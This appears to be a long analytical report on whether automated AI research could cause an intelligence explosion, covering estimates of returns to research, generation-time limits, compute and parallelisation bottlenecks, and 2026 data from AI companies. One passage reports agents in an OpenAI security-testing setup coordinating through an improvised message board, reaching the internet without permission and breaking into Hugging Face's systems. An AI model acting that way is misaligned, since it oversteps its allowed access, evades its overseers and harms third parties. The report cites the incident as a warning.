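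When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and all of them together would take about 46 months. When r is 0.75, each takes 1.15 times as long, and the twentieth doubling alone takes seven years. Eventually r must fall below 1, so the practical question is how far progress gets before then.

Even with r at 1.5, progress in this example accelerates gently at first. It takes about three and a half years to become ten times as fast as at the start, and by then software is 100,000 times as efficient. If software could not improve that much, progress would never reach that speed.

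### Estimates from the history of AI research

The most widely used estimates of r for AI come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. For each field, they needed to know how fast research effort had grown and how fast software had improved.

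Nobody has a good record of how many people worked in each field, so they instead counted papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For software, they used existing estimates of the average yearly improvement. They then estimated r using Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. Their central estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9.

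Tadepalli compares these with other published figures and a new estimate. Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision in 2025, and Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024.

| Source | What it measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Software in several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
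| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values above and below 1. The central estimate is below 1 for chess, which has the best data because the ratings of chess programs show their improvement year by year. For the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume steady progress.

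The paper counts are also a doubtful measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. If effort in the wider field grew more slowly than the count suggests, the true r is higher. Chan and colleagues describe a bias in the opposite direction. Compute grew enormously over the same years, and some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains only in large training runs. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to hardware, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

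Ho and Whitfill tried to account for this using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled. They guessed from OpenAI's budget that compute made up about two-thirds of its research input. These figures give an r of just under 1. But only labour would grow in a software-driven explosion, so they argue that every estimate of r should be cut to a third, under a standard assumption about how labour and compute combine. That would reduce even the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

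So the same article contains evidence for an explosion and a correction that would rule out self-sustaining acceleration. The article concludes that more statistical analysis of the same data would add little, and it proposes experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each group discovers.

### Ten times as fast within a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the uncorrected estimates to work out how fast an explosion might go. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling in their example takes 76 per cent as long as the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. They state that this result holds only if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears.

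It also depends on λ. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With r unchanged, progress takes 23 months to become ten times as fast if λ is 1, and 37 months if λ is 0.6.

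The length of the first doubling matters just as much. The 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 works out to one doubling every nine months, and using nine months as the length of the first doubling would double all of these times.

However, the calculation starts from today's pace, and full automation would first add an enormous number of researchers. If the effective workforce suddenly grew 100-fold and λ was 0.6, progress would at once become about 16 times as fast. With r at 0.75, it would then slow down, but the first ten doublings in the worked example would still take less than eight months instead of ten years. Acceleration therefore can't sustain itself when r is below 1, but years of progress could still happen within months. A shortage of compute for experiments might prevent this, since the extra researchers could not test most of their ideas.

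### More researchers or better ones

The model treats an improvement in AI as an increase in the number of researchers. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill say that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. For the same reason, Ord says that the equations describe an "efficiency explosion" and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He thinks the model may give a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

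This affects what A should measure. If A measures how efficiently a developer can run a model, doubling A doubles the number of artificial researchers. But most estimates of r use training efficiency, which gives a developer a more capable model for the same compute. Treating that model as equivalent to twice as many researchers is a guess. The guess could be too low, because one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

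Tadepalli deals with the problem by dividing AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of artificial labour. People always keep some share of the work in this model, so an explosion would not require full automation.

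To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. Using an assumption about how much research work consists of very long tasks, Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, compared with the same threshold of 1.

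Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives returns of 1.07. The efficiency estimate combines one measurement of how efficiently models run with three of how efficiently they are trained. The first is closest to the quantity used in the theoretical model and would give returns of 1.36 by itself, but it comes from a small set of AI models over a short period.

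Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. This is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges themselves are uncertain and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training. The simulation is more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, but existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

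### Four kinds of friction

Diminishing returns are only one of the frictions that Chan and colleagues consider. They discuss four:

1. **Diminishing returns.** These would probably not prevent an explosion, since the central estimates of r are above 1, but this judgement relies on limited data and simplified models.
2. **Compute and data.** The evidence on compute is mixed, because Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reached opposite results depending on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Data could be a bottleneck in some fields, such as biology, more than in mathematics or programming.
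3. **Tasks that are hard to automate.** Indirect evidence suggests that these need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.
4. **Processes that take time.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody has direct evidence of how much such delays would matter.

This evidence seems to justify the claim that an explosion is possible, but showing that it is likely would require better answers on at least compute and delays. Chan and colleagues also accept that AI still contributes too little to research to set off an explosion, though they expect the gap to keep narrowing.

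### The case for preparing early

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before the question is settled, because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. It could bring medical cures years sooner, but also dangers before defences against them were ready. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

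They also fear that people would lose the opportunity and the expertise to supervise research. As a warning, they cite an incident in which OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents, isolated from one another, to work on security tests. The agents communicated through an improvised message board, accessed the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Third, they fear that a state could turn a small lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to attack first.

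The paper proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities may increase, ways to pause particular research in data centres, and emergency plans. It warns that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. It also concedes that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

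Other proposals would improve the estimates. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies should have to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Independent auditors might also work inside the companies. Outsiders now have to estimate r from counts of published papers and partial figures from one company's budget, while the companies have much better records of their own research.

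## Whether the length of each cycle and limited computing power would hold it back

The equations behind the estimates of r assume that AI progress is continuous and that every software improvement speeds up research immediately. But developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, calculates how much this delay matters. Developers also need chips, both for experiments and for running artificial researchers. Economists have tried to measure how much the shortage of chips matters, with contradictory results.

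### Growth that outruns every exponential but stays finite

In the Jones-type model, progress that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula, which makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of A, the level of technology. With other formulas, such as the one Kurzweil favoured, growth can outrun every exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord's main example is similar:

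dA/dt = A × log A

Under this formula, the number of digits in A grows exponentially, whereas in ordinary exponential growth A gains about the same number of digits every year. In the table, A starts at 10 and, under this formula, its logarithm doubles every year. The other two columns start with the same growth rate.

| Time | Exponential growth | Speed proportional to A log A | Speed proportional to A² |
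|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 | 26 | 50 |
| 1 year | 49 | 100 | infinite after 7.5 months |
| 3 years | 1,200 | 100 million | – |
| 10 years | 85 million | 1 followed by 1,024 zeros | – |

In the A log A column, A is squared every year. It takes a year to go from 10 to 100 and another to go from 100 to 10,000. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, at a year each, so A never gets there. In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take a finite time. Ord's general test is to add up the time that every small gain in A would take as A rises without limit. Growth is singular if the total is finite.

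A log A growth could happen if A were the number of artificial researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to log A, perhaps because they learn from one another. But few formulas give growth that is faster than exponential without being singular. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 is enough to make growth singular, and if ideas became slightly harder to find, growth could be slower than exponential. Ord would have considered this intermediate kind of growth little more than a footnote if AI progress were smooth.

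### Why the generation time has to shrink

Feedback usually comes in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, and the volume rises each time it does. Ord calls the time one trip round such a loop takes the generation time, and in AI it can be months.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, singular growth is impossible. Only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the improvements are.

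Ord's theorem states exactly what singular growth requires when progress comes in steps. Both of these conditions must hold:

1. **The Zeno condition.** The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
2. **The boundlessness condition.** The measure of ability eventually passes every finite level if the generations continue forever.

The first condition is that the generation times add up to a finite total. It is named after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter stages. Generation times that keep halving meet it, as in the four-year series. Times of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also approach zero, but they shrink too slowly to meet it, and their sum grows without limit.

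The second condition is much easier to meet. Ability can rise by the same amount in every generation, or even by a shrinking amount, as long as the total gain has no upper limit. Singular growth therefore depends mainly on speeding up the cycles, because larger gains per cycle cannot make up for cycles that take too long.

However, singular growth can be less dramatic than non-singular growth. Ord compares two imaginary systems. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies ability, A, by 2 to the power A. In the second, the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, but adds only 1/n to ability. Only the second system's growth is singular, becoming infinite after about a century. Yet if both start with an ability of 1, after four generations, or just over two years, the first has reached a number with 620 digits and the second has reached about 3.

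The theorem therefore corrects models that predict a singularity, but we can learn little from it about how dangerous the years before one would be. For example, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and automates 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. If each generation takes some minimum time, ability would still be finite at the end of those six years, but it could be extremely high.

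### Reading the early figures

Suppose an AI system's score on some test rises by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the score would be about 310 times as high after a year and would never become infinite. Yet this growth is faster than exponential, which under the usual equation would mean that a singularity was coming. The doubling time would shrink towards zero, while the generation time could stay at one month. Ord therefore warns against using the doubling time as a substitute for the generation time.

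No measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future course of the curve. Cunningham and colleagues likewise point out that self-sustaining acceleration at one moment may not last, since the elasticities that produce it can fall. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

The choice of measure can also mislead, because a score could reach infinity in the real world without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers, for example, often measure reliability by how long a system runs between failures. A system that improves from one failure in ten tasks to one in a thousand raises its success rate from 90 to 99.9 per cent. If it becomes fully reliable, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, but the success rate is only 100 per cent.

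Ord thinks METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, could become infinite while a system's abilities were still limited. This would happen if the system could do every kind of task in the test perfectly, at any length, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Using the logarithm of a score causes less trouble. It can make exponential growth look steady, as chess ratings do, but it doesn't affect whether growth is singular, because if a score goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

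### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord considers it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But that software is a small part of what makes the agent good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. A better pretraining method takes months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

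If each generation improves ability by the same proportion, Ord expects something like this:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential only during this phase.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
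4. Further improvements become hard to find, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

The table shows how the first three phases might look. Every generation doubles ability, and the first takes three months. In the last two columns, each generation takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Generations | Gain in ability | Always 3 months | Shrinking without limit | Shrinking to 1 month |
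|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32× | 15 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 1,024× | 30 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 20 | about a million times | 5 years | 26 months | 30 months |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ times | 12.5 years | 30 months | 5 years |
| Endlessly many | no limit | no limit | 30 months | no limit |

Only the fourth column shows singular growth. But a one-month minimum doesn't change the first ten generations and adds only about three months to the first twenty. If the plateau were a million times today's level, people living through the acceleration would hardly notice whether the minimum applied.

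The plateau could also come long before the limits of intelligence itself, which Ord notes people often assume an explosion would reach. Progress might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or at limits set by the available training data. A system could also become so large and complex that further improvements stopped working.

None of this makes recursive self-improvement safe, in Ord's view, since even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

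### How long training takes

The training run is probably the longest unavoidable wait at present, and can take three months or more for a leading model. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days.

The length of training runs for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects the trend to end at around nine months, probably in 2027. Longer runs are not worthwhile because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) had used this argument to put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

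The same argument implies that an explosion would shorten training runs. Suppose a developer needs a model by a certain date, has a fixed number of chips and cannot change the algorithm once training has begun. Starting earlier gives the model more training but means using an older algorithm. The best run length is about 1.4 times the time software efficiency takes to double. That is about six and a half months if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and would be about 20 days if software progress became ten times as fast. So the recent lengthening of runs does not mean that generation times would keep growing after AI took over the research.

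If training runs stayed at three months, faster progress would have to come in larger jumps. With software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a tenfold acceleration would mean nearly 27 doublings a year. A developer completing four runs a year would need about a 100-fold efficiency gain from one run to the next. That is possible in principle, but researchers would have to find and test all those improvements without a new base model to help them.

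Chan and colleagues mention two ways around the delay. A developer can improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, without repeating the pretraining. More efficient training would let a developer reach a given level of ability sooner. Eth and Davidson made a similar argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), pointing out that better algorithms had already made both training runs and experiments more efficient.

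However, a developer can't get the full benefit of both faster training and a better model. If an algorithm becomes eight times as efficient, the developer can train an equally good model in 11 days instead of three months, or spend three months training a much better one. Ord expects these methods to reduce generation times substantially but eventually to reach a limit. He suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times for both pretraining and post-training.

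### When more researchers can replace chips

Even if training became very quick, researchers would still have to find out which ideas work. Suppose a company has 100 ideas for improving its models and enough chips to test ten. If more careful thought can identify the ten best ideas, extra researchers make up for the missing chips. If nobody can tell which ideas work without testing them, extra researchers only add to the list of untested ideas. Economists call labour and compute substitutes in the first case and complements in the second.

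Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, companies use σ per cent more compute per researcher. Researchers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, companies need them in fixed proportions.

The table shows how much faster research would go if the number of researchers rose while compute stayed the same. It assumes that labour and compute have equal weight at the start and that researchers do not duplicate one another's work.

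| σ | 100 times as many researchers | A million times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no faster | no faster | no faster |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 6× | 24× | 32× |
| 1 | 10× | 1,000× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35× | about 320,000× | no limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a case like the third row, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress only about 30 times as fast. This would prevent singular growth, but 30 years of progress in one year would still count as an explosion in the looser sense. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find. A σ of 0.5 would be a much more serious obstacle, since even unlimited researchers could only double the speed.

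### One set of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected figures on staff, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their first model uses the total amount of compute available for research and gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. Their second model uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

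The answers differ because the same trend has opposite explanations in the two models. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute rather than wages. Computing became much cheaper, so in the first model they must have bought much more of it in place of labour. But the leading AI models grew so fast that an experiment near their scale became more expensive. In the second model, then, companies kept paying for experiments as the price rose, which suggests that they could not do without them.

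If σ is above 1, a fixed supply of chips is not a lasting obstacle, and an explosion depends on whether AI's research capacity grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that explosive growth without more chips would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If ideas did become easier to find, a fixed team of people would also make ever-faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

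Neither estimate is very secure. Whitfill and Wu report similar results when they change the data or the method. This holds for the second model, but the first estimate was 0.89, slightly within the range for complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently, and 1.49 when they used data from 2020 onwards.

The weakest figures are those for research compute. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. The exact ratio doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

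Wu later co-wrote *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which gives evidence against the ratio itself. It uses figures that two AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they sold shares to the public. The companies spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, such as experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. This makes a single figure from one company look like a poor guide, but it does not show how the ratio changed at the four companies in the earlier study.

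More efficient software might also let researchers run some of the missing experiments. If it halves the compute needed for each experiment and each artificial researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of both. In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill accepted that if every input to research grows explosively, it no longer matters whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. But efficiency increases the number of experiments only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, greater efficiency makes both bigger, and a company can run no more experiments than before.

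The main question is therefore how well small experiments predict what will work at large scale. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this would not change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion, but AI researchers who kept getting better at predicting from small experiments could escape the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already make some predictions from very small models. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale take the most compute to find.

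To decide between the two models, Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Researchers could choose the best of many algorithms using small runs alone, then try all of them in large runs to see whether the choice was right. The first model would be closer to the truth if the choice was usually right, and the second if the algorithms' ranking kept changing as the runs grew.

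Assigning compute budgets at random, which they also propose, would measure σ more directly. If teams with many researchers and few chips discovered nearly as much as teams with plenty of both, that would show that labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ. Outsiders would find it hard to run a convincing test at the largest scale, though, because only a few companies can afford such training runs.

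### How much research can happen at once

Even with enough chips, a company might not be able to use millions of researchers at once. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard models handle this badly. Although they allow for some duplication, enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast in these models.

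The estimates in the paper by Chan and colleagues show how large a speed-up this assumption has to cover. Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers suddenly had the equivalent of 20 million. If λ, which measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, is 0.6, progress would become about 250 times as fast. A year's progress would take 35 hours, much less than a large training run takes. Trammell makes the same point with a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and start again.

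Two things limit how much AI research can happen at once. Experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more experiments but does not make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that raises these limits, such as faster chips, accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

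What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of researchers, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but still faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

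Trammell's argument therefore weakens only the case for an explosion. An r above 1 is no longer enough to show that acceleration would continue, but an r below 1 still rules out self-sustaining acceleration without more hardware.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to think alike, as Lambert also argued. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but AI teams are currently much less varied.

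Early tests of AI research agents support the idea that coordination matters. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system that runs many experiments at once and uses the best results to choose what to try next. When its developers instead ran the attempts separately and kept the best one, the extra chips soon stopped helping, and the system did no better than with a single chip.

In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents that could run several experiments at once did worse than agents that ran them one after another. They spent their time fixing coordination problems instead of testing more ideas. One agent started three training jobs, received empty progress reports and ended with a score of zero. Better agents may well avoid such mistakes, so this is weaker evidence of a lasting limit than the result from *AIRA_2*.

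Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and the same amount of time. They could see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, two effects that are mixed together in the historical data.

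## How strong the feedback loop is now, and when it might run away

In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's model Claude writes about 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90 per cent if they include scripts and experimental code. Before February 2025, it was only a few per cent.

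Anthropic also estimates how much of its model research and development Claude leads. This share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction, with people still supervising, as the Los Angeles Times explains in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

### What the companies' figures measure

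Neither share measures how much faster research has become. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason, raised in the discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, is that people test more ideas in code when code is easier to produce, but may find good ones no more often than before.

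The 26 per cent is also hard to interpret. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude also helps with the work that people lead, but people have to check its output, and The Next Web reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Part of the improvement may come from researchers giving agents different tasks, as a Russian news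 report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also notes.

The same report describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If they judged correctly, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In March, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff, who reported a fourfold gain. The models, the work and the survey question all differed, and answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found little useful evidence in it, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

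People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's specialists in post-training and safety said people had come up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning.

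### Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed

The best evidence on the speed of research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

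Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, allowing for other uncertainties, put the overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but considered this figure very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

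Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR thought that report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

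OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

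Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that several measures of progress clearly accelerated after developers introduced reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's finding is good evidence that AI is helping Anthropic improve its models faster, but it can't show that the acceleration would continue without more people and chips.

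### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without outside help. Their condition, from September 2026, multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better software > 1

The returns to research are the same quantity as r. Software efficiency has been tripling every year, and so has research effort, so they estimate the returns at about 1. To estimate the last quantity, they looked at how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying software efficiency by the same factor adds the same number of points. Doubling efficiency would then add about 4.5 points.

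If g is the gain in research effort per point, the condition becomes:

1 × 6.5 × g > 1, so g > 0.154

Each extra point must therefore add about 15 per cent to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points less. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's staff survey. Spread over 16 points, it gives:

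g = ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent

6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56

So the loop was a little over half as strong as it would need to be. With returns of 1, research effort has to double each time software efficiency doubles, or progress slows. On this estimate, the better AI multiplies effort by only about 1.5, and the company has to make up the difference with more people and chips.

The weakest input is g, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8. The 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, so the recent figure could be higher. In October, Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude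 Mythos 5. If that model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, these answers would put the loop above the threshold. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them quickly in informal polls, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much.

The returns to research are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software becomes ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. That would raise the returns to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would already exceed it. Faster growth in research effort would imply lower returns and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that total effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation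 assumes.

### Nearly strong enough, or five to ten times too weak

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) gives a much lower estimate, arguing that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the disagreement is about the numbers that go into it. The table shows what each estimate implies if the returns to research and the 6.5 stay the same.

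| Estimate | Strength of the loop | Gain in research effort over 16 points | Effort after software efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 1 | 12× | 2× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | 4× | 1.5× |
| Naam, five times too weak | 0.2 | 1.6× | 1.15× |
| Naam, ten times too weak | 0.1 | 1.3× | 1.07× |

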